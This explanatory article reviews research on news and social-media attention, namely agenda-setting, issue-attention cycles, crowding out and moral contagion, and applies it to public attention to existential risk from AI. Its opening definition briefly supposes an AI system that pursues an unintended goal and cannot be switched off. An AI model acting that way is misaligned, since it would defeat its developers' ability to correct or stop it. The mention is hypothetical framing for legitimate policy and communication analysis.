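# Public attention to existential risk from AI and its competition with online controversies

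## What does it mean for an issue to have public attention?

Public attention to existential risk from AI is the amount of news coverage, online discussion and political debate about the possibility that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The subject competes for attention with everything else in the news, including other AI stories, such as those about lost jobs, chatbots that harm teenagers, feuds between technology executives, and whether a chatbot leans left or right. People who follow AI policy disagree about whether such stories draw attention away from warnings about extinction. Answering that question requires a clear definition of attention and a way to measure it. Political scientists and communication researchers have worked on both problems since the late 1960s, mostly without AI in mind, and their methods apply here too.

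Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. This could happen, for example, if a system outperforms its developers at most tasks, pursues a goal they did not intend, and cannot be switched off. Present harms are damage that AI already does or is about to do, such as when a fraudster clones a daughter's voice to get money from her parents. A controversy is a public dispute about the conduct, character or politics of a person, company or product, such as whether the head of an AI company lied to his board. One news story can cover more than one of these. If former employees accuse a chief executive of ignoring warnings about extinction, the story is about both his conduct and existential risk, and a researcher who has to put it in a single category will fail to record one of those subjects.

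### Awareness, attention, concern and salience

Public attention is different from awareness, concern and salience, though the four words mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech. Awareness is whether a person has heard of an issue. Attention is the coverage, searches, posts or speaking time an issue receives in a given period. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked directly about the issue. Salience is how high the issue ranks when people must weigh it against others.

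Denise, a hypothetical survey respondent, has heard that AI might wipe out humanity, so she is aware of the issue. She tells an interviewer, sincerely, that she is very worried about it, so her concern is high. But in the past month she has read only one article on the subject, searched for nothing and mentioned it to nobody, so she has given it little attention. When the interviewer asks an open-ended question about the most important problem facing the country, she says prices, and when asked for another, she says health insurance. She doesn't mention AI, so its salience for her is low.

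Her answers are consistent with one another, as a simple formula shows. In *On the Salience of Political Issues*, the political scientist Wlezien (2003) separates how much an issue matters to a person from how badly things are going on it. The weight she gives the issue is *b*, with all her weights adding up to 1, and |*S* − *Q*| is the distance between what she wants (*S*) and what she gets (*Q*). In the simplest version, the size of an "important problem" is *b* × |*S* − *Q*|, and the "most important problem" is the issue with the largest product.

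Suppose Denise gives prices a weight of 0.5, health insurance 0.3 and AI 0.2, and the distances on a ten-point scale are 6, 8 and 9. The products are 3.0 for prices, 2.4 for health insurance and 1.8 for AI. She thinks AI is going worst, but she still names the other two ahead of it. If inflation then eases and insurance gets cheaper, so that the distance drops from 6 to 3 on prices and from 8 to 5 on health insurance, both products fall to 1.5. AI moves to the top of her list at 1.8, though she has not changed her mind about it.

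### Three agendas and how to measure them

Researchers call a ranking of issues by prominence an agenda, and they distinguish between the agendas of the media, the public and policymakers. Agenda-setting occurs when an issue's prominence on one agenda influences its prominence on another.

Researchers usually measure the media agenda by counting articles that contain certain words. The main weakness of this method is that the result depends heavily on which words they choose. A search for "existential risk" misses articles about scientists who fear losing control of their machines if those articles don't use the phrase, while a search for "AI" also returns articles about product launches and earnings reports. A count also gives a front-page investigation the same weight as an article that mentions the issue only in its last paragraph, unless someone reads and sorts the articles.

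Surveys and search volume are two common measures of the public agenda. Search volume is cheap, available daily, and records something people did, unlike a survey answer. But it reveals little about why they searched, since a frightened parent, a student writing an essay and a fan of a film about killer robots may all type the same phrase.

An older measure of public attention is the open survey question about the most important problem facing the nation, which Gallup has asked Americans for decades. Its main weakness is that the answers change when other issues get better or worse. Wlezien tested this on Gallup responses from 1973 to 2000. He used an index of leading economic indicators as a proxy for the state of the economy, and the share of Americans who disliked Russia minus the share who liked it as a proxy for international threat. When the economy worsened, more people named economic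 problems and fewer named defence. Together the two indicators accounted for about 73 percent of the variation in economic answers and about 68 percent of the variation in answers that concerned neither the economy nor foreign affairs. These percentages are somewhat uncertain because the series has only 28 yearly points, slow-moving series can line up by accident, and the Russia question stopped in 1994, after which Wlezien carried its last value forward. The direction of the result is hard to dispute, though, and it matters for AI because more people might name AI simply because the economy had a good year.

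Researchers measure the policy agenda by counting hearings, bills or minutes of speaking time in a legislature. These records are complete and go back a long way. But a committee chairman can easily call a hearing, and a hearing commits nobody to a vote, so the number of hearings can rise for years without any change in the law.

### Chapel Hill, 1968

The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press is often unsuccessful at telling people what to think but very good at telling them what to think about. McCombs and Shaw tested this claim in their 1972 paper, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*.

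Between 18 September and 6 October 1968, during the US presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill. They picked names at random from the voter lists of five precincts and kept only people who had not definitely decided how to vote, since these seemed the most open to campaign news. Each respondent named the two or three main things that the government should do something about, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over nearly the same weeks, the researchers coded the political content of the nine outlets that supplied almost all of the town's political news: four newspapers from Durham and Raleigh, the *New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek*, and the evening broadcasts of NBC and CBS. They separated major items from minor ones instead of relying on bare counts. A television story was major if it ran for at least 45 seconds or was one of the three lead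 stories.

The correlation between the media's emphasis on the main issues and the voters' emphasis on them was +0.967 for major items and +0.979 for minor ones, where +1 would be a perfect match. Figures this high deserve some suspicion because the paper's breakdown of coverage has only five issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights), so a shift in one of them can change the coefficient a lot. The town's pooled answers also resembled only the pooled news, which doesn't show whether any one voter's list resembled what that voter had read.

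A less famous result in the paper is in some ways more persuasive. Forty-five of the respondents leaned towards a candidate, and in 18 of 24 comparisons their lists of issues matched the news as a whole better than the news about their own side. The opposite should have happened if people attend mainly to news about their own side. McCombs and Shaw also found that much of the campaign coverage didn't discuss any issue. Analysis of the race itself, such as whether the candidate could win, made up 35 percent of the major coverage of Wallace, 30 percent for Humphrey and 25 percent for Nixon.

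None of this establishes whether newspapers influenced voters or voters influenced newspapers. If both ranked Vietnam near the top, voters may have followed editors, editors may have covered what they knew their readers cared about, or both may have been responding to a war in which Americans were dying every week. Each explanation predicts the same correlation, and the timing cannot distinguish between them because the interviews and the news come from the same few weeks.

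McCombs and Shaw conceded that their correlations did not prove agenda-setting, but they gave three reasons to believe in it. Few voters ever see a candidate in person, they argued, so most of what people know about national politics reaches them through the media. Other research had found that journalists and their audiences disagree about what is newsworthy, which makes it unlikely that editors had guessed what voters cared about. And none of the nine outlets came from Chapel Hill, so they could hardly have been following its voters. But Chapel Hill's voters may have worried about the same things as readers everywhere else, and national editors could have been following those readers. The first argument is stronger for remote subjects such as existential risk from AI, which almost nobody has experienced directly, than for familiar ones such as rising prices, which people notice without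 a newspaper.

### Deciding by lot what the news covers

Researchers can isolate the effect of news coverage by randomizing when a subject gets covered. King, Schneer and White (2017) did this in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, after years of negotiation with American news outlets, most of them small. For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write articles on one subject within a broad policy area chosen by the researchers, such as immigration, climate or jobs. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar and flipped a coin to decide in which one the outlets would publish and promote their articles, usually starting on a Tuesday. In the other week, the outlets carried on as normal. Because the coin decided which week got the articles, neither reader demand nor outside events could explain a consistent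 difference between the two weeks.

The team ran 35 such experiments between October 2014 and March 2016 and counted Twitter posts in each policy area. Participating outlets published about three more articles in the area in an average treatment week than in an average control week (10.66 against 7.72). Posts in the whole policy area rose by 19.4 percent on the first day. Over the week the articles produced 13,166 extra posts, equal to 10.4 percent of an average week's volume. The often-quoted figure of 62.7 percent compares that week of extra posts with a single average day's volume. More people posted, so the increase did not come only from the same enthusiasts writing more. By the sixth day the effect had fallen to about zero.

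This is good evidence that coverage causes public discussion, but much weaker evidence of how much discussion it causes. King and colleagues kept adding experiments until the result reached statistical significance, which is sensible when each observation takes a national news week but tends to inflate the estimate. By their own account, a rough interval would run from about zero to twice the figure they report. They chose quiet weeks and excluded breaking news, so the experiment provides little evidence about weeks when a scandal is running. The outlets included *The Nation*, *Ms. Magazine* and *Truthout*, and AI was not among the eleven policy areas. For scale, the researchers report that the effect was about a hundredth the size of the increase in tweets after a new episode of the television drama *Scandal*.

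Posting about an issue is a form of attention, but it may not change how concerned people are about the issue or how salient it is to them. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which volunteers from the readership of Focus Online, a large German news site, saw a copy of its homepage with one story that was either true or false. In the experiment on crime, 68.5 percent of those who saw the true story, that crime had fallen, afterwards identified the trend correctly, compared with 35.2 percent of those who saw the false one. Yet the two groups felt about equally safe walking alone after dark and held similar views on facial recognition in public places. Experiments on unemployment, energy and the gender pay gap had similar results. Participants saw one page once and answered questions immediately,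 so the finding does not rule out a slow effect from months of coverage. The experiments also did not compare coverage with no coverage, as a test of agenda-setting would need to. Still, they are a reason not to assume that readers who learn something about a danger become more worried about it.

### The issue-attention cycle

The Twitter effect lasted less than a week. Over months and years, according to the economist Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, American public attention to a domestic problem tends to follow a regular course, in which the problem leaps into prominence, stays there briefly and fades while still largely unsolved. He was writing about the environment, which had recently become a popular cause, and he wondered how long the enthusiasm would last. Downs divided the course into five stages:

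1. In the *pre-problem stage* the problem exists, and some experts or interest groups may be alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they will be once people take an interest.
2. *Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm* follow, often after dramatic events such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967. People are frightened and at the same time confident that the country can fix the problem fairly soon.
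3. Then comes a spreading *realisation of the cost*. A real solution would take a great deal of money and would also take something away from people who benefit from the present arrangement, as drivers benefit from the cars that cause smog.
4. *Intense interest declines*. Some people get discouraged, others push the subject out of their minds because it threatens them, and others are bored. By this time a different issue is usually entering its own second stage and has the advantage of novelty.
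5. In the *post-problem stage* the issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals. It does not return to where it began, because the agencies and programmes that people set up during the period of enthusiasm usually survive. Poverty had faded as a central issue by 1972, but the Office of Economic Opportunity, which dated from the War on Poverty, was still running programmes.

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority, usually under 15 percent of the population. They arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and they are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves.

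Existential risk from AI fits this description in part. Many people and some very rich companies benefit from the technology that would create the danger, and there is seldom anything to film. But nobody has yet suffered the harm, so there is no afflicted minority to keep raising the subject when public interest fades. The claim that conditions are worst before the public notices may also be wrong for AI. If the people warning about the risk are right, the danger grows as AI systems become more capable, and it could be greatest after the public has grown bored with the subject.

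Downs's article offers less evidence for the cycle than its fame suggests, though many readers find the description familiar. He drew it from his own observation of American politics, used no article counts or polls to mark where one stage ends and the next begins, and allowed the stages to vary in length from issue to issue. A fall in coverage of AI risk could therefore be the fourth stage or an ordinary lull in the second, and someone watching it happen could not tell which.

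## Does attention to one issue come at the expense of another?

Downs noticed that by the time people tire of one problem, a newer one is usually attracting interest. The newer problem may have drawn attention away from the old one, or people may have been losing interest anyway. Only the first would be crowding out, in which more attention to one issue causes less attention to another.

Unequal coverage doesn't prove that one issue takes attention from another. Madeleine McCann, a British three-year-old, disappeared in Portugal in 2007. Seven years later, British broadcasters still ran as many stories about her as about all environmental issues combined, according to an article in The Conversation. But those stories may not have displaced any environmental coverage, since editors might otherwise have given the airtime to football.

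### Why agendas have limits

Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The rise and fall of social problems*, treat public attention as a scarce resource. Social problems compete for it in public arenas, such as the news media, and each arena has a *carrying capacity*, a limit on how many problems it can hold at once. Success in one arena can lead to success in others. For example, news coverage of a legislative hearing can give a legislator a reason to hold another. They argue that because a problem needs sustained drama to keep its place, competition produces waves of new definitions of the same problem. Geels and Penna (2015) summarise the outcome as a hierarchy in which a few problems reach "celebrity status", a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists work to keep them alive, and most stay on the margins.

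*Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) proposes a stricter, zero-sum theory of agenda-setting, in which an issue can rise on the public agenda only if another falls. An American network newscast at the time had about 22 minutes after commercials, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* usually had eight stories and a photograph. Cable channels and newsletters were already adding space, but Zhu thought the audience was the tighter limit, because more outlets don't give people more time. Even when pollsters let people name as many important problems as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five. People's sympathy is limited too, and Zhu borrows Hilgartner and Bosk's term "surplus compassion" for the concern they have left for remote problems after dealing with their own.

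### Gaining coverage while losing share

Space for news has grown enormously since 1992, which makes crowding out harder to define. Suppose a news site publishes 100 stories a week, ten of them about existential risk from AI. Two technology executives start a feud, and the site gives it 20 stories. If the total stays at 100 and the editors cut everything else evenly, existential risk loses two stories. Suppose instead that the feud attracts so many readers that the site hires more reporters and publishes 200 stories a week, 15 of them about existential risk. The issue then gets five more stories a week than before the feud, but its share of the total falls from 10% to 7.5%.

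| Week | All stories | Stories on existential risk | Share | Number seen by someone who reads 20 stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the feud | 100 | 10 | 10% | 2 |
| Feud, same total | 100 | 8 | 8% | 1.6 |
| Feud, larger total | 200 | 15 | 7.5% | 1.5 |

The last column assumes that the reader picks stories at random. She sees slightly less about existential risk when the site has grown, even though it publishes almost twice as much on the subject. A legislative aide who reads everything on the subject is better off with the larger site. So the share matters more for a casual reader and the count matters more for a specialist, and a researcher who measures only the share can reach the opposite conclusion from one who measures only the count. Shares are also biased towards finding crowding out, because any new topic lowers the share of every other topic even if people write just as much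 about them as before.

### Zhu's model and what he found

Zhu expressed his theory as an equation for the change in an issue's salience from one week to the next:

Δ*P* = *b* × Σ(*M* × *Qᵢ*) − *c* × Σ(*Nᵢ* × *P*)

*P* is the percentage of people who name the issue as the country's most important problem, and *M* is the number of news stories about it. *Qᵢ* and *Nᵢ* are the same quantities for a competing issue *i*, and Σ sums over all the competing issues. The quantities on the right side of the equation are from the previous week. The first term is recruitment, in which stories about the issue lead people who were concerned about something else to switch to it. The second is defection, in which stories about other issues lead people who were concerned about this one to switch away. The numbers *b* and *c* are the strengths of the two processes.

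Suppose AI competes only with the economy, and *b* and *c* are both 0.01. In a given week, 10 percent of people name AI and 40 percent name the economy, and there are 5 stories about AI and 20 about the economy. AI gains 0.01 × 5 × 40 = 2 percentage points and loses 0.01 × 20 × 10 = 2, so its share doesn't change. If economic stories double to 40 and AI stories stay at 5, AI still gains 2 points but loses 4, and its share falls from 10 percent to 8. In this model, an issue can lose public attention even if its own coverage doesn't fall.

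Zhu tested the model on 48 weeks between June 1990 and April 1991, using the three problems that Americans named most often: the federal budget deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the recession. He counted stories on the front page of the *New York Times* and on the evening news of ABC, CBS and NBC, and measured public concern with 16 national polls. The deficit and the war competed as he expected. Deficit stories shifted concern from the war to the deficit, with a coefficient of 0.53, and war stories shifted it the other way, with 0.47. The deficit gained mostly around the government shutdown of October 1990. The war gained after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, and again when the American-led allies built up their forces for the attack.

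The recession was an exception, because stories about the deficit or the war *increased* the number of people concerned about it. Zhu attributed this to reporters speculating about the damage to the economy. Stories about the recession seemed to draw people away from the other two issues, but these estimates were not statistically significant. Zhu counts four of his six relationships as fitting the zero-sum theory, but two of those four are the insignificant ones, so the firm support comes only from the relationships between the deficit and the war.

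Zhu's measure of salience also favours the theory. When pollsters record only one most important problem per person, the percentages can't add up to more than 100, so one answer can gain only if another loses. Zhu filled the gaps between 16 polls with straight lines to get 48 weekly values, which made the data look more plentiful than they were. He concedes that his three issues covered only 40 percent of the public's answers, and that national totals can't show whether any individual switched from one issue to another. His study is still a useful warning against looking at one issue at a time, because in a preliminary test, models that left out the competing issues overstated the effect of coverage by between 30 and 78 percent.

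### Disasters during the Olympics

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a 15-year-old shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. The Columbine massacre had happened a month earlier, so the American television networks covered the new shooting extensively and didn't mention the storm. About a year before, a storm of similar size had struck India when there was less other news. The networks covered that one, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which entitled the victims to relief from the US government. He made no declaration for the 1999 storm, and its victims got no US relief.

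*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) tested whether this was more than a coincidence, using data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The networks covered about 10 percent of these disasters, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to about 20 percent. Simply comparing covered and uncovered disasters would not have shown whether coverage led to relief, because the worst disasters get more of both. The study therefore needed something that affects coverage but is unrelated to how badly the victims need help.

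The study used two indicators of how much other news competed with a disaster for coverage. One was the Olympic Games, which take up a lot of airtime on dates that organisers fix years ahead. The other was *news pressure*, the number of minutes a typical evening broadcast gave to its top three items, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. On 3 October 1995, when a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, the top three items took up 16 and a half minutes on average, and NBC covered nothing else.

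When the top three news items ran 2.4 minutes longer, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and its chance of receiving relief fell by 3 points. A disaster during the Olympics was 5 points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief.

These effects look more serious when converted into numbers of deaths. In one version of the estimates, each extra minute of news pressure lowers the chance of relief by 0.78 percentage points, while each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of the death toll raises it by 4.42 points. The highest news pressure in that calculation is 9.77 minutes above the lowest. A disaster at the highest pressure must therefore kill *e*^(0.0078 × 9.77 / 0.0442), or about 5.6, times as many people as one at the lowest to have the same chance of relief. By the same method, a disaster during the Olympics must kill about three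 times as many people as one on an ordinary day.

The Olympics might have reduced relief even without affecting the news, by distracting officials or creating political trouble that kept them busy. Eisensee and Strömberg removed the four most political summer Games (1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984) and got the same result. They also removed the third of observations with the highest news pressure in each year, reasoning that a slow news day does not in itself make an ambassador more generous. The estimated effect of coverage on relief hardly changed, though it became much less precise, so news coverage remains the most plausible explanation for the drop in relief.

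Crowding out hurt borderline stories most. Some disasters, such as the Indian Ocean earthquake of 2004, were certain to get relief with or without news coverage, and many small ones had no chance of getting it. For the average disaster, coverage raised the probability of relief by at most about 16 percentage points. For disasters that made the news only if little else was happening, the estimate was around 70 points, with a wide margin of error. An expert's warning about AI that isn't tied to a new event is probably a borderline story too, since an editor can run it at any time or not at all.

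Slow disasters are also less likely to be covered than sudden ones. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that for every person killed by a volcano, 38,920 people would have to die in a food shortage for it to have the same chance of coverage. Their estimate is for American networks in the last century, but Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar preference in 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. Coverage of foreign disasters still favoured earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

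Still, foreign disaster relief is an unusually quick and cheap decision. During the study period, an ambassador's declaration initially released up to $25,000, and officials could then approve more. A law on AI needs many people's consent over months or years, so a single busy news week is much less likely to determine whether it passes.

### Do people stop worrying when they stop paying attention?

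Psychologists have proposed that people have a *finite pool of worry*, so worrying more about a new threat leaves them less worried about older ones. A separate hypothesis, the *finite pool of attention*, holds only that people who pay more attention to one threat pay less to others. The distinction matters because people may go on worrying about a danger after it has left the news. The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a chance to test both hypotheses on climate change.

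*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports on a survey of 2,777 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019, 1,858 of whom answered again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. On three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", it dropped by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent COVID-19. For the future of the United Kingdom, the figures were 42 and 43 percent.

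Attention to the climate fell sharply over the same period. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145 percent of geolocated British tweets in the year to February 2020, and in 0.064 percent from March to August 2020. An increase in other tweets could explain some of this fall, but tweets containing "covid" were only 1.5 percent of the total. If nothing else had changed, adding them would have lowered the share for "climate" to about 0.143 percent. Either people wrote far fewer tweets about the climate, or they more than doubled their tweets about everything else.

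The survey is limited by the lack of a comparison group that lived through those 14 months without a pandemic. School strikes, Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires happened in the same period and may have raised concern by about as much as the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues doubt this, since very few respondents had taken part in the protests, and people who had heard about these events didn't change their views noticeably more than people who hadn't. A bigger problem is that most of the questions were about whether climate change is real and serious, and someone can answer yes to both without worrying about climate change.

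For *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Italy and China during the pandemic and tracked attention on Twitter and in the news. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change decreased, but worry about climate change did not. They conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention but that there is limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review of stress and sleep among young people, describes the findings on the finite pool of worry as mixed and cites evidence that worry about the climate falls during armed conflicts.

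Concern might also fade slowly if an issue stays out of sight for long enough. The psychologist Leaf Van Boven and his colleagues found in experiments that drawing people's attention to an environmental risk, even for a moment, could make it seem more frightening and more worth reducing, according to his university, CU Boulder (2020). He infers that a risk seems smaller when people aren't thinking about it. Evensen and colleagues found almost no sign that concern about climate change had faded after three months of lockdown, but they suspect it had become a permanent worry for many people in Britain. Attitudes tend to become more stable as a subject becomes familiar, and the idea that AI could cause human extinction is newer to most people than climate change, so concern about it may be easier to displace.

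### Distraction on purpose

Some people deliberately create news to hide other news. In August 2014, an earthquake killed and injured thousands in the Chinese province of Yunnan. Within hours, Chinese media were full of an internet celebrity's apparent confession to gambling and prostitution, and the Chinese Red Cross begged the public to ignore the scandal. Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker (2020), in *Using the president's tweets to understand political diversion*, describe this as a concerted government effort to distract people from its poor preparation for the earthquake. They wanted to know whether an elected politician, who can't give orders to the press, could do something similar with Twitter.

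One study covered the first two years of Donald Trump's first presidency, from January 2017 to January 2019. For most of that time, the special prosecutor Robert Mueller was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election and possible links between Russian officials and the Trump campaign. The researchers measured how often the *New York Times* and ABC's evening news mentioned Russia or Mueller, and how often Trump tweeted the words "China", "jobs" or "immigration", which represented his favourite subjects. On days with more coverage of the investigation, he used these words more, by about one extra mention for every five ABC headlines. Each extra mention was followed by about 0.4 fewer mentions of "Russia" or "Mueller" in the next day's *New York Times*.

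The evidence that Trump changed the subject is stronger than the evidence that the press followed him. The drop in coverage fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance at each outlet, and was significant only when the researchers averaged the two. They then repeated the analysis with every pair of words in his Twitter vocabulary, looking for pairs that he used more as coverage of the investigation rose and that preceded a fall in that coverage. They found many more such pairs than when they scrambled the timeline of his tweets. When they replaced coverage of the investigation with coverage of harmless subjects such as skiing and gardening, only 2 of 7,425 pairs showed the pattern.

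The researchers' comparison with Brexit, which was also in the news throughout but posed no danger to Trump, is weaker. Coverage of Brexit had no significant link with his use of the three words, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a link as strong as the one for the Mueller investigation.

The study was observational, so something else may have affected both the tweets and the news. Suppose trade talks with China collapse on a Tuesday. The president tweets about China, and on Wednesday the newspaper gives the talks some of the space that Mueller would have had. In the data this looks like a successful diversion, but the newspaper would have run the same stories if the president had said nothing. Lewandowsky and colleagues controlled for differences between weeks and for coverage on previous days, and calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn their results.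 But controlling for differences between weeks doesn't remove the effect of a story that breaks on a Tuesday. Lewandowsky and colleagues accept that they haven't proved causation, particularly for the drop in coverage, and that they can't tell whether Trump was diverting attention deliberately. A coin toss like the one King and colleagues used with their news outlets could test causation, but the president would have to agree to let it decide his tweets.

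### When crowding out is strong, weak or absent

Attention to one issue often increases attention to related issues. Eisensee and Strömberg looked for "disaster fatigue" and found the opposite. The networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent within the previous three days. Similarly, when interest in one environmental issue surged on the main news programme of Swedish public television between 1961 and 2010, coverage of other environmental issues tended to rise too. Wars and economic crises, however, have crowded environmental issues out of the news.

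Two subjects can also be so closely related that they compete for the same role in a story. After the *Sewol* ferry disaster in South Korea in 2014, the government and the ferry's owner were both obvious targets for blame, and attention to one displaced attention to the other in both news and social media. A feud between AI executives could draw attention to extinction risk or away from it. It might lead a reporter to ask what the executives disagree about and then write about extinction, or it might give readers someone to dislike and leave the danger to the last paragraph.

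How often issues compete for attention and how often they help each other is still unsettled, according to *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022), a study of the American public agenda from 1958 to 2020. Zhu had proposed the zero-sum theory thirty years earlier. The evidence is clearer about when one issue crowds out another. The effect is strong when space is fixed, the competing story is large and unrelated, and the displaced story could easily have waited. It is weak for events so big that editors will cover them in any week, and it seems to affect people's long-held worries much less than what they read and post about. It can disappear or reverse when one issue gives reporters a reason to bring up another, as the Gulf War did for the recession.

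## Why do personal and partisan disputes spread so well on social media?

A newspaper editor decides for all readers whether a feud between two executives gets the space that a warning about extinction might have had. On social media, that depends on what millions of users click, share and reply to, and on software that ranks posts using predictions of what each user will do next. Twitter (now X) has around 42 million daily users, who together write some 400 million posts a day but each read only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a 2025 review.

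Posts compete for attention in stages. Someone scrolling through her feed notices a post and stops, and she may then share it or reply. The platform uses her reaction, along with many others, to predict who else will respond, and shows the post to more or fewer people. The process then repeats with them. Writers can see which of their posts did well, which gives them a reason to write more of the same kind. Researchers have measured several of these stages separately, mostly with posts about American politics.

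### What people click on

The best evidence on the first stage comes from Upworthy, a website that became famous for click-bait in the 2010s. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story. The site showed a few of them to different visitors at random and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials, with 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million views. It used a standard dictionary to count negative words, such as "wrong" and "awful", and positive ones, such as "love" and "beautiful". In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent.

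The effect of negative words is small in absolute terms. The average headline got a click from 1.39 percent of the people who saw it. One more negative word would raise that to about 1.42 percent, which is 32 more clicks per 100,000 views.

All the headlines in a trial led to the same story, so the result doesn't just mean that bad events are more interesting than good ones. Upworthy randomised whole headlines rather than single words, so it is less certain that the negative words themselves attracted the clicks. In one trial, a headline that asked readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss had a click rate of 0.92 percent, compared with 0.21 percent for one that told them to give 12 minutes if they supported the troops. The first contains a negative word and the second a positive one, but the first also says what happened and who behaved badly, while the second reveals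 almost nothing about the story.

### What people share

Sharing a post, unlike clicking on it, shows other people what the sharer cares about. This may be why research on sharing has concentrated on moral language. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They sorted the words from a moral dictionary and an emotional dictionary into three groups: 329 that appeared only in the moral dictionary, such as "duty", 819 that appeared only in the emotional one, such as "fear", and 159 that appeared in both, such as "hate".

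Each additional word from the group of 159 *moral-emotional* words predicted 19 percent more retweets for gun control, 17 percent more for same-sex marriage and 24 percent more for climate change, an average of 20 percent. These estimates adjust for other things that affect retweets, such as the author's number of followers. Purely moral words made little or no difference. Purely emotional words made no difference for gun control, but predicted 15 percent more retweets for same-sex marriage and 8 percent more for climate change. Brady and his colleagues called the effect of moral-emotional words *moral contagion*.

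The extra retweets came disproportionately from the author's own political side. The researchers estimated each user's ideology from the accounts they followed, then compared retweets by people who shared the author's politics with retweets by those who didn't. The effect of a moral-emotional word was about 34 percent larger on the author's own side for climate change and 20 percent larger for gun control, though the gun control result was only just statistically significant. The difference was unclear for same-sex marriage.

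In experiments by Brady and Van Bavel (2025), moral-emotional language made participants more willing to share a message, and strong partisans were especially willing. People who shared such messages looked more committed to their own side, but less open-minded and less worth talking to across the political divide. This suggests that people can benefit from sharing an angry post about an AI company by looking loyal to their side, even if their friends learn nothing from it.

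### Moral words and the letters X, Y and Z

*Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* (2021) seriously challenges the 2017 finding that moral-emotional words predict wider sharing. Burton, Cruz and Hahn reproduced the result in the original data, then applied the same method to six other collections of tweets, on subjects such as Brexit, the #MeToo movement and the COVID-19 pandemic. Moral-emotional words predicted wider sharing in only two of the six, the tweets about COVID-19 and the Mueller report. The COVID-19 effect disappeared once they adjusted for the same factors as the original study.

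They then counted how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. The count predicted wider sharing in four of the six collections, and in five of them it predicted sharing better than the count of moral-emotional words did. These letters don't make people share tweets, but longer tweets may have been shared more and had room for more of every letter. Since the method can link sharing to letters that don't cause it, it can't establish on its own that moral-emotional words do, however many tweets it uses.

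In later tests, posts with more moral-emotional words were also shared more, though the effect was smaller than in the original study. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original study on 849,266 new posts, using an analysis plan fixed in advance. Each moral-emotional word predicted 15 percent more shares. The paper also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, with 4.8 million observations. The pooled estimate is 13 percent per word, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 to 20, according to FORRT's entry for *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* in an online atlas of replications.

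Two of these researchers had also worked on the 2017 study, but the advance plan and the other laboratories' data make it unlikely that the result depends on convenient choices in the analysis. People who write "hate" may still differ from other people in ways that also affect sharing. The experiments avoid that problem, but they measured whether participants intended to share a message, and intending to share a message is easier than sharing it under one's own name.

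Counting words is also a crude way to measure morality, since "I hate Mondays" scores the same as "I hate what they did to her". *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025), a work in progress, used a language model to judge the moral content of tweets in nine collections, three from the original study and six from the critique. Tweets with more moral content spread significantly further in seven of the nine. The estimated increases ranged from 17 to 273 percent, but they are for moral content in general, so they are not comparable with the 13 percent. The model was also wrong about whether a tweet was moral in more than a quarter of test cases. It now seems fairly safe to believe that moral posts spread further, but how much further remains uncertain.

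### What 13 percent per word amounts to

Suppose a post about an AI company would get 100 shares on average without any moral-emotional words. If each such word multiplies the expected number of shares by 1.13, a version with three of them would get about 144 (100 × 1.13³). At the ends of the confidence interval, it would get 119 (100 × 1.06³) or 173 (100 × 1.20³).

For most people the gain is negligible. Between 70 and 77 percent of the tweets in the 2017 study got no retweets, and the averages depend on a small number of posts that did very well. For someone who would have expected one share, adding the three words raises the expected number to 1.44.

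A feud between famous executives has another advantage, because each of them may have millions of followers who see the first insult before anyone has shared it. The 2017 estimates adjust for follower numbers, so this advantage adds to the estimated effect of the wording.

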